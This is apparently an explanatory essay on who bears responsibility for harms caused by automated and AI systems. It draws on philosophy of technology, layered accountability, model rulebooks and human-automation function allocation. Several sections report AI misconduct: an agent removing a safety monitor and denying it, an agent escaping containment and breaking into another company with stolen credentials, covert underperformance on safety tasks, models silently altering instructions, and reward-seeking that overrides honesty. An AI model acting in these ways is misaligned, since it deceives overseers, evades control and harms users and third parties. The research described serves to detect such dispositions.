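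By Latour's measure, the defeat device did the work of an accomplice who would otherwise have had to switch each car's emissions equipment on before a test and off afterwards. Latour uses the same word, "actant", for people and things that make a difference. Fritz and colleagues quote his conclusion about shootings: "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants." Taken literally, this would give the defeat device some of the responsibility for the fraud, but it is unclear what that would mean, since software cannot pay a fine or answer the EPA's questions. Latour's measure of an artefact's contribution is useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion about responsibility.

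### Technological mediation

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek takes up the idea of scripts but doubts that designers control them. *Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) traces an artefact's influence to the expectations designers build in, the ways users interpret it, and effects that nobody planned. Inventors developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, but users made it a general means of communication. Revolving doors keep out draughts as intended, but also block people in wheelchairs.

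Verbeek calls this influence mediation, and it affects perception as well as action. An ultrasound scan can measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The scan therefore presents the unborn child to its parents in terms of health and disease, and may affect their decisions about the pregnancy. The defeat device also affected perception by making a car that polluted on the road look clean in a test. The triad of managers, engineers and software leaves out the regulators whom the device misled.

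Verbeek concludes that designers have more responsibility than engineering ethics usually gives them. Besides checking that a product works safely, they should try to predict how it will influence people's behaviour, and perhaps design that influence deliberately, as with a water-saving showerhead. Critics object that deliberate influence threatens freedom and puts engineers in charge of moral questions that belong to democratic politics. Verbeek replies that laws also restrict freedom, and that technologies influence people whether or not designers think about it. In response to the objection about democracy, Verbeek agrees that designers should not decide alone and proposes involving users, companies and pressure groups while a product is still in development.

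In later work, Verbeek treats moral agency, intention and freedom as products of people and technology together, but still wants to hold people responsible, especially designers. Fritz and colleagues object that if these capacities belong only to the combination, no individual has what responsibility requires. Blaming a Volkswagen engineer, for example, assumes that the engineer, and not just the combination of engineer, software and test, was free to refuse.

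### Degrees of agency and agents without minds

The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer treat agency as a matter of degree, with three levels. Something is at the lowest level if it causes a change, at the middle level if it could also have acted differently, and at the highest level if people explain its behaviour by its intentions. Volkswagen's catalytic converters were at the lowest level. The defeat device was a very simple case of the middle level, since it switched between two modes according to its sensors. The engineers were at the highest level.

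An AI that chose among thousands of possible designs would be far more capable at the middle level than the device it produced. Johnson and Verdicchio's category of causal agency includes both the AI and the device, so it does not distinguish between them in this respect. However, the levels describe behaviour and do not by themselves determine who deserves blame.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders do not require an agent to have a mind. As Fritz and colleagues explain, Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. At a level that leaves out mental states, an agent is any system that responds to its surroundings (interactive), works without direct instruction (autonomous) and learns (adaptive). It is a moral agent if its actions have morally good or bad consequences. A program that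 screens job applications can meet all these conditions, and if it discriminates against women, it is a moral agent that has done something bad.

The AI that replaced Volkswagen's engineers would probably also be a moral agent by this definition. The defeat device is a harder case because it followed fixed instructions, although an observer who saw only its changing behaviour might think it was adapting. Floridi and Sanders do not hold artificial agents morally responsible, since that would require intentions. They call these agents "accountable", meaning that people may modify, disconnect or delete them when they cause harm.

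Floridi's reasoning is that users and designers cannot foresee everything a learning system will do, so ordinary ethics places too heavy a burden on them. Fritz and colleagues reply that people can repair or delete a harmful program without calling it a moral agent, and warn that the label could excuse the people involved too early. At Volkswagen, deleting the defeat device would have stopped the deception but would not have shown whether the managers had encouraged it.

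### Artefacts as moral factors

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, tries to recognise the influence of artefacts without calling them agents. Brey reserves "moral agent" for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to act morally, and that are responsible for what they do. A "moral factor" is anything that helps bring about a morally significant outcome or action. Moral factors include artefacts, people, animals, natural objects and organisations.

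A factor is positive if it supports a moral principle and negative if it undermines one. Brey also classifies factors as intentional or accidental, based on the intentions of the artefact's designers and users. A speed bump that slows traffic is an intentional positive factor for road safety, while a pothole with the same effect is an accidental one. Volkswagen's defeat device was an intentional negative factor. If an AI had produced the same code without any person intending the result, it would be an accidental factor. The classification therefore identifies a moral difference between the two cases that inspecting the software would not reveal.

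Brey calls the study of such factors structural ethics. It involves analysing how a network of people and things produces an outcome, evaluating the network and recommending changes. To protect privacy under camera surveillance, for example, one would examine the software, the operators' training, the rules they follow and who can enter the room with the screens. At Volkswagen, one would also examine the emissions test, which software could recognise. The next step, individual ethics, is to judge which people acted wrongly. In Brey's scheme, only people can be responsible, but their responsibility may extend to the artefacts they made or used.

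Brey's main objection to calling artefacts agents is that it hides what is special about people. He is responding to an unpublished 2004 paper by Thomas Powers and Johnson, who counted a speed bump as a moral agent because its designers had given it a purpose. Brey replies that a speed bump has no beliefs or desires, and that only the traffic planners intend cars to slow down. People can also argue with a planner, but they can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. Fritz and colleagues raise a similar objection to triadic agency. They think it distinguishes the contributions of people and computers almost correctly, but that using "agency" for both is misleading, and they suggest words such as "factor" or "cause".

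Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that they use the word "agency" to draw attention to the effects of technology, which they think people too often neglect, and that they guard against confusion by tying responsibility to intentional agency alone. In the Volkswagen case, an investigator using either their vocabulary or Brey's would look to the same managers and engineers. Brey's is less likely to mislead, and it covers parties outside the triad, such as regulators. But the triad, unlike a list of factors, shows who delegated what to whom.

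Their reasons for reserving responsibility for people are weaker. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the point of responsibility is to motivate people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can prevent harm. If that is the whole point, a future machine that reliably changed its behaviour in response to blame might qualify as responsible, even if it had no intentions. Brey's reason is that artificial agents lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. He accepts that some future systems may be able to deliberate about right and wrong, and suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents".

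## Whose intentions shape a trained AI system

An investigator could point to the lines of code that made Volkswagen's defeat device switch off the emissions equipment. A trained AI system has no such lines, because its developers choose a goal and supply data, and a training process then adjusts the model's parameters, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs score well against the goal. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour or can easily work it out from the parameters. Hilbert argues that responsibility can still follow human intentions, because people made deliberate choices at every stage.

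### Specified objectives and learned dispositions

People choose the objective function, or scoring formula, in every kind of machine learning. In supervised learning, people label examples and choose a formula that penalises wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, they define a reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more of it. Most large language models first learn to predict the next word or word fragment, and developers then refine them with rewards based on people's judgements of their answers. Even in "unsupervised" learning, a researcher selects the objective. Hilbert compares this kind of learning to working under "management by objectives", where the employee still follows orders.

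A disposition is what the trained model tends to do. The training objective does not fully determine it, because different behaviours can earn the same score on the training data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A pneumonia classifier similarly learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Nobody chose these dispositions, even though people chose the objectives used in training.

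In other cases the system meets its objective, but the objective itself is flawed. Hilbert cites an American health-care algorithm that gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients because its designers had used past costs as a stand-in for medical need.

The example car could fail in either way. If its manufacturer trained the software with a heavy penalty for hard braking, late braking might result from that objective. If the software had learned to detect cyclists partly by their shadows, which works in daylight, its failure on an unlit road would come from a disposition that no engineer chose.

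### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert numbers the five layers from 0. Alignment, in layer 1, is training meant to make a model behave as its developers want.

| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | What they answer for | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors, AI developer | What the system optimises | Basic capabilities, dispositions and known failure modes | Rewarding fast, smooth, collision-free trips |
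| 1. Training and alignment | AI developer | Data, model design and feedback | The same as layer 0 | Training mostly on daylight recordings |
| 2. Deployment | Provider or deployer | The use, the audience, standing instructions and safeguards | Suitability for the use, warnings and promises | Running the car after dark |
| 3. User interaction | User | Prompts, including deliberate misuse | Their instructions, and heeding warnings | Entering the destination |
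| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to accept or correct what the system does | Noticing signs of harm and acting on them | Watching the road, following up reports of late braking |

Hilbert calls the developer's share "structural", the deployer's "contextual" and the user's "instrumental". Their relative sizes depend on the case, and Hilbert gives no percentages. In one example, a chatbot runs web searches separately and does not connect a prompt about a school shooting with later queries about a particular school's map and local gun stores. Hilbert assigns more responsibility to the company that designed the chat interface without memory between turns, and less to the company that trained the underlying model.

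The last layer is the least clearly assigned. Hilbert lists users and operators as its actors, but elsewhere expects companies to monitor the products they test on the public and quickly compensate people harmed by them.

A person's responsibility for a choice depends on how specifically they intended the result and how well they could foresee it. Hilbert illustrates this with dice. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows what every roll will show. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the range of results, but not any particular roll. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, a clear warning might shift responsibility from the maker to the user. (Hilbert puts the chance of five identical rolls at 0.01%, which is right for one particular number. For any number it is about 0.08%.) A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chooses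 the process that makes some answers more likely than others, but not what the model writes to a given user.

### Three questions and four gaps

Hilbert asks three questions at each layer to assign responsibility in a particular case. The questions draw on ordinary legal reasoning, including the reasoning in recent American lawsuits against AI and social media companies.

Attributing conduct to a party means asking whether the conduct was the party's own and under what description the party intended it. The manufacturer of the example car intended to train the software on daylight recordings, but it did not intend the software to miss cyclists at night. As for the missed cyclists, the manufacturer can only have been reckless or negligent.

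Causation depends on whether the party's choice contributed to the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable. When unplanned behaviour emerges in training, Hilbert asks whether that general kind of harm was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. For example, poor detection in the dark is easy to foresee, and training on night recordings would probably have helped.

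The apportionment question asks how large each party's share should be, given the answers to the first two questions. If nobody can separate the contributions, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability, which would let the cyclist claim the full amount from any party. Hilbert also warns against multiplying probabilities across the layers to calculate shares, because each layer influences the later ones.

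Hilbert considers this framework sufficient for most cases but admits four gaps:

1. **Many contributors.** One company may supply the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth deploy it, which makes each share hard to prove. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American pollution law, which makes each contributor pay its share unless it shows otherwise, or from the pooled fund for vaccine injuries.
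2. **Opacity.** A victim has to show what a company should have done differently, but cannot trace the harm to a setting somewhere in a billion parameters. Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when a foreseeable kind of harm occurs, and let the company prove that it took adequate care.
3. **Changes after release.** Product liability looks for a defect at the time of sale, but a customer may later remove a model's safeguards. Hilbert would then reduce the developer's share and increase the deployer's or user's.
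4. **Slow courts.** Lawsuits take years. Hilbert estimates, from OpenAI's own figures, that ChatGPT handles two million messages a week that show signs of psychosis or mania. The suggested remedy is a specialised regulator that could require approval before the riskiest systems go on sale.

Full disclosure by the manufacturer and the fleet company would not close the first gap, because converting "specificity" and "foreseeability" into percentages would still require a further rule. The manufacturer knew more about the software and the fleet company knew more about the road, but Hilbert does not explain how to weigh one kind of knowledge against the other.

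### Ranking the people a model serves

The intentions that shape a model can conflict. For example, a deployer might forbid what a user requests, and either might ask for something the developer prohibits. AI companies therefore publish rules about whose instructions should take priority, and train their models to follow those rules.

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. ("Developers" here are businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, so they are deployers in the sense of the car example.) OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the five levels of authority in the Spec's "chain of command", in order, as root, system, developer, user and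 guideline. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this order fundamentally unchanged in the latest revision.

Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and no instruction in a conversation can override them. Users can override user-level defaults by explicitly asking, and context alone can override guidelines. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives two examples. A model should refuse to help a user make a bomb because a hard safety rule outranks the request. It should generally agree to "roast" a user who asks, since users can override the lower-level default against abuse.

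The model must also interpret its instructions. OpenAI wants it to consider how users might feel on reflection, and perhaps to point out that they could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Under the version it published in January 2026, Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, operators (the deployers) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict, because operators cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

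Suppose the fleet company installs a chat assistant in the example car and instructs it not to discuss the manufacturer's tests of the car. Before an evening trip, the user asks whether the car is safe in the dark. In OpenAI's chain of command, the company's instruction has developer-level authority and outranks the user's question, so the assistant should not discuss the tests. Anthropic's constitution also lets businesses restrict topics, but Claude should tell the user that it cannot help with this question, so the user can look elsewhere.

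Now suppose the company instructs the assistant to say that the car passed its night tests, when nobody ran any. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse, because operators may not make it deceive users in ways that damage their interests. In OpenAI's scheme, the answer depends on the level of the rule that the lie would break. The company can override a user-level default but not a root-level rule. According to Mowshowitz, the new version of the Spec puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when it describes the purpose of the root level. Lying to a paying passenger about safety would probably be illegal, so a model that followed the Spec should also refuse.

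The two instructions also affect the user's responsibility differently. A user who gets a plain refusal at least knows that the assistant has left a question unanswered, but one who is lied to would set off believing something false, as the company intended, and would have a much better excuse under the knowledge condition.

These rules describe how companies want their models to behave, but training does not reliably produce that behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

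In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models the same 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. The two Claude models did it most often in legal work, at 70.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of these changes over four turns, Claude admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. These admissions are weaker evidence than the counts, since a model under repeated pressure may simply agree with the accusation. In Hilbert's scheme, a disposition like this belongs to the developer's layers, whether or not anyone at Anthropic wanted it.

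### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied *reward-seeking*, another disposition that developers do not want. During RL, a program called a grader scores the model's work. A model is reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

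Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a model that wants a good grade and a model that wants to do the task well behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough, since it can act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs and measured how their behaviour changed:

1. They chose two incompatible behaviours, such as writing a repeated operation in the programming language Python as a "list comprehension" or as a "for-loop".
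2. They trained one copy of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. These implied that graders reward comprehensions, while another authority prefers loops. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

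Setting the grader against another authority was necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The measure of reward-seeking is the "grader gap":

*grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it − rate when their preferences are reversed*

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities and 100 percentage points for one that always obeys the grader.

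The team applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in one RL run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. RL had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

The same happened with honesty. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had implied that graders reward completing the task, and 9% if they had implied that graders reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points.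 In the 87% condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, so the model was acting against what it had learned about its developer's wishes.

The team tested the method on models with known dispositions. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy favoured. Another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for rewards, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

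These experiments show that RL can strengthen a disposition that developers never specified. They do not measure how often released models seek rewards, because the o3 versions came from a single run without safety training and the researchers had implanted the beliefs. Released models can also depart from their developers' wishes. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks.

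### Does the chain of intention ever break?

Hilbert holds that the chain of human intention behind an AI system "is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". It would break only if a system rewrote its own objective function and replaced every goal it had inherited from people. Reward-seeking does not break the chain, because OpenAI chose both the grader and the rewards. Training in which one AI model scores another does not break it either, because people gave the scoring model its task.

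Hilbert would probably say much the same about the o3 results as Johnson said about malicious code that learns, that choosing an unpredictable method is itself an intentional act. Hilbert makes a similar argument about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran an agent with its safety classifiers switched off to measure how well it could do on a cybersecurity test. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into another company, Hugging Face, to get a higher score. Hilbert argues that when a system behaves unexpectedly in serving a goal people set, those people bear more responsibility for setting it.

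This reply shows that people decided to train the model, chose its rewards and put it to use. Others can therefore ask them for their reasons, which is what Porter and colleagues call attributability. The reply does not show that those people intended the disposition. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to one's end. But the means OpenAI's staff took was to run an unrestricted agent. The agent found the further step of breaking into Hugging Face, and staff who had not considered that step could not have intended it.

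The reply also works for any result, so no experiment on a trained model could show that the chain had broken. As with Johnson and Verdicchio's superintelligence, fault depends on what people could have foreseen, and here the o3 results support Hilbert's position. A developer could once have said that nobody knew RL might have this effect, but that excuse is much weaker after July 2026. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training, and a developer who skips these checks may have failed to take a reasonable precaution. The hardest cases for Hilbert are those in which nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had similar cases in mind when he argued in 2004 that learning machines could leave no one responsible.

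Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that there may be "no traceable causal connection" between a decision and any particular person. This is because an AI agent may combine a language model, tools and other software from different owners, and its effective design changes with each request. He assigns responsibility "downstream", to whoever accepts an output and acts on it, because they could have refused. In his account, software that acts on a language model's advice is responsible for doing so, and its owner is ultimately responsible for the software.

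In the car example, this principle would shift attention from the manufacturer to the fleet company, which did not have to accept the software or run it at night. It would also leave some responsibility with the user, who chose to ride in the car. The principle is less convincing for the last two seconds before the collision, when the user had almost no chance to refuse anything.

Hilbert and Burgess both compare AI systems to children. Hilbert notes that parents can be liable for what a 15-year-old does with the family car. Burgess imagines that the law might treat an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. The comparison is awkward for Hilbert because parents are not normally liable for their grown children, even though they chose to have them and shaped their characters. Hilbert therefore needs to explain why a machine could never become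 responsible for its own actions, as a child does. It is not enough that people chose the machine's objective function, since parents also choose what to reward.

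## Which tasks go to the machine, and with what authority

Before a manufacturer trains driving software, it has to decide which parts of the driving the software will do. Engineers call this function allocation. They divide a job into functions, compare how well people and machines perform each one, assign each function to people, machines or both, and decide how much the machine may do without human approval.

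### Fitts's list

The comparison goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors. It contains 11 statements about the strengths of people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full. According to the 1951 report, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

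Taken literally, the list means automating every function that machines perform better and leaving the rest to people. Software would hold a car in its lane for an hour. In 1951, recognising that a wobbling light ahead is a bicycle would have been left to the person, but the example car's software does that too. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could name chess, lip-reading and face recognition as tasks at which computers sometimes beat people, and AI systems now do much of the reasoning and improvising that the list reserved for humans.

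The rule does not settle who should do tasks that people and machines do equally well, or that neither does well, such as watching an empty road for a rare danger. It also assigns each function permanently, although a driver and a car can take turns. The psychologist James Reason described a further difficulty: if engineers can describe a task exactly, a machine should perform it, and if they cannot, it falls to the "ill-defined flexibility of a human being". People therefore get whatever is left over, whether or not it makes a job that anyone can do. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

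### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of automation, usually given as ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 it acts without waiting. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

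If the example car comes up behind a slow bus, it might suggest overtaking (level 4), overtake once the user presses a button (level 5), overtake unless the user cancels within five seconds (level 6), or overtake and then display a message (level 7).

This scale mostly describes who makes a decision. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended it in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage has its own level of automation. For example, a night-vision display automates much of the information acquisition but leaves the driver to decide and brake. An automatic emergency braking system automates all four stages.

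Their model comes with a design procedure. The designer chooses a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, trust in the machine and skills. If the effects are bad, the designer changes the level and asks again. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do, which may require another change.

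In the example car, this last check should have exposed the problem with night driving. Software that detects cyclists poorly in the dark fails at the acquisition stage. Because the later stages are also highly automated, the car does not brake when the software misses a cyclist. A designer who followed the procedure could have lowered the level of automation after dark or prevented the software from driving at night.

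### Layers of driving and of cooperation

The levels of automation describe how much a machine does, but not which parts of the driving task. In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels: strategic, tactical and operational. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (2019), Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues match these roughly to navigation (planning the route), guidance (choosing the next manoeuvre) and control (keeping the vehicle stable and on course).

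These levels resemble the planner, sequencer and controller of a robot, but a person and a machine can both work at each one. Flemisch and colleagues illustrate this with people carrying a table. Two carriers control its movement, a third person who can see the whole room tells them when to turn, and all three may have agreed beforehand where the table should go and why. If a robot replaces one carrier, it shares control with the other but may have no part in the plan.

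In one three-layer model, control is shared when both partners act at the same time and traded when they take turns. Supervisory control, in which a person watches the machine and steps in when necessary, counts as traded control. The arrangement can differ between layers. In "H-Mode", which is modelled on a rider and a horse, a driver with a "tight rein" does about 80% of the controlling and the machine 20%. With a "loose rein" the proportions are reversed, and with a "secured rein" the machine does everything.

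Flemisch and colleagues add a fourth, "cooperational" layer that runs across the other three. In this layer, the partners communicate about the cooperation itself, such as who is doing what and whether the other partner can manage it. A carrier who asks "Have you got it?" before letting go of the table is working at this layer. The example car's takeover warning also belongs here because it concerns who should drive.

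The table combines the four layers with the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

| Layer | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: the trip | Software reads maps and traffic reports | Software compares routes | Fleet company sets roads and hours, user picks the destination, software picks the route | Software follows the route |
| Tactical: the next manoeuvre | Software's sensors, with the user watching | Software and user both judge whether it is safe | Software, unless the user overrules it | Software |
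| Operational: steering and braking | Software's sensors, with the user watching | Software | Software, unless the user takes over | Software, unless the user takes over |
| Cooperational: who is driving | Software checks its sensors, user listens for the warning | Software estimates whether it can continue | Software decides when to warn, user decides how to respond | User takes the wheel |

The only action left to the user during the trip is to take the wheel, which happens rarely and only when something has gone wrong.

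### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such a job is so hard. In the industrial plants and aircraft it discusses, designers who regarded operators as unreliable automated as much as they could, which removed the easy parts of the job. The operators kept the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it failed, and automation made these difficult tasks harder.

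Monitoring is difficult because people cannot pay close attention for long when little is happening. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Operators who are made to keep a written log can still write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a car might correct its steering for a slowly deflating tyre until it can no longer hold the road.

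Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the machine's decisions. If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, nobody can verify in real time that it is deciding correctly. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced plant operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and will have to take over in unusual conditions that call for more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, whereas the user of the example car had two seconds.

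Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, training them on simulators, and shutting the process down automatically where that is cheap and simple. If a failure develops within a few seconds, she thinks the response must be automatic and reliable, "whatever the investment needed". If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the system. By this standard, the car should never have relied on its user to avoid a cyclist whom the software had detected late. She adds that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

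### Can a machine simply take a person's place?

Bainbridge considered Fitts's approach insufficient, and Dekker and Woods (2002) reject it altogether in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "Men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that dividing tasks by who does them best treats automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over one task and everything else stays the same. In practice, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. The user of the example car, for instance, has to supervise software, which requires different skills from driving and can fail in different ways.

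Dekker and Woods would therefore replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?" Christoffersen and Woods (2002) offer one answer in *How to make automated systems team players*. They want machines to be observable and directable, so that people can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it easily. The car could display the objects it had detected and show when its view was poor. It could also let the user tell it to slow down without taking over completely.

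Improvements of this kind can fail in the same way as automation. An irony, in Bainbridge's sense, is a solution that makes the problem bigger. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies this idea to human factors, the field that tries to solve these problems mainly through training, procedures, design and more automation. For example, if the manufacturer responded to the accident by adding three more warning sounds, the user would have more alarms to interpret in the same two seconds.

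Some researchers have criticized the levels of automation. David Kaber, who had helped develop such scales, proposed that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree, and want researchers to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) still find levels valuable for engineers but not clear enough for users. Drivers experience modes, such as "assisted" or "highly automated", and the transitions between them. If there are too many modes, they can lose track of which one the car is in.

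De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts, noting that his report anticipated much of the later criticism. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over if the machines broke down, predicted that pilots who relied on an autopilot would lose some manual skill, and recommended giving operators active roles. It also described four degrees of automation, from fully automatic control to human control with better displays.

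De Winter and Dodou also treat the list as a scientific theory of how engineers allocate functions, not as a design manual. Such a theory should be simple and general, and more detailed models often lose that generality. A 2008 model, for example, calculated a driver's workload from age, speed and road curvature so that the car could delay its messages at busy moments. De Winter and Dodou doubt that the calculations would hold outside a laboratory.

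Their best argument is that an engineer cannot use theories of human-machine teamwork to decide whether to automate a particular function. Someone will make that decision even without a theory to guide it. The manufacturer of the example car has to decide whether the software may brake by itself, and advice to make the car and user work well together does not settle this.

Even if the other arguments are right, much of the criticism stands. If the report contained warnings that the list lacks, engineers who use only the list are missing what matters most for safety. A theory's prediction that engineers will automate whatever machines do better can be correct even if they would be wrong to do so. The critics have shown that designers need more than a comparison of abilities to design a job, but not that they can do without one.

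### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

A division of tasks can also give someone a role they can't fulfil, which Porter and colleagues consider unfair. In 2012, Flemisch's group proposed a test for this, based on four concepts. Ability is having the skill and resources to do something, including enough time. Authority is permission to do it. Control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility includes the duties people assign in advance and the judgement they make afterwards.

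The test is that an actor's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability:

*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*

Each term stands for a share of the task, such as steering or the whole of driving. It is unfair to make people responsible for something they are not allowed to do or cannot do, and unwise to authorise them to do something they cannot. An actor needs both ability and authority to have control, but these are not enough, because the actor still has to act. Whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility. When a parent and a small child cross a busy road, for example, the child is less able to judge the traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and is responsible if something goes wrong.

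Authority consists of permission to control the car and permission to change who controls it. For instance, a car might be allowed to steer but not to transfer control to the driver. It could only suggest that the driver take over.

#### The diagram in words

Flemisch's group draws these relations along a horizontal scale, which runs from the person doing all the driving at the left end to the machine doing all of it at the right. A bar above the scale shows which divisions of control the person can handle, and a bar below shows which the machine can handle. Small boxes mark the divisions the designers permit, with a solid outline around the one in use and dashed outlines around the others. A solid arrow means that a partner may switch to another box, and a dashed arrow means that the partner may only propose the switch.

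A vertical line marks how control is actually divided, the letter C marks how it is supposed to be divided, and R marks how responsibility is divided. The car may show C on a display. The machine's share of responsibility belongs to the people and organisations behind it, which fits Porter and colleagues' view that machines cannot have duties.

On a clear day, both bars for the example car would run the full length of the scale, and the box in use would be near the right end. After dark, the software's bar would shrink from the right, because the software could no longer manage without help. The highly automated box would lie outside the software's ability, and the designers should make it unavailable. In the last two seconds before the collision, the user's bar would almost disappear, because a person cannot understand the situation and react in time. If the R were still placed so that the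 user had most of the responsibility, it would exceed the user's ability and fail the test.

#### Handing over control

Flemisch's group applied these ideas in HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles. Its cars had to request a handover before their ability declined. The software stayed in control until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on the wheel or a pedal. The researchers call this an interlocked transition. If the driver did not respond, the car performed a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which meant stopping safely and waiting.

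This prevents a control deficit, in which each partner assumes the other is driving. The opposite mistake is a control surplus, in which both try to drive at once. A surplus annoys drivers but is fairly easy to correct by giving them more control, whereas a deficit can cause a crash.

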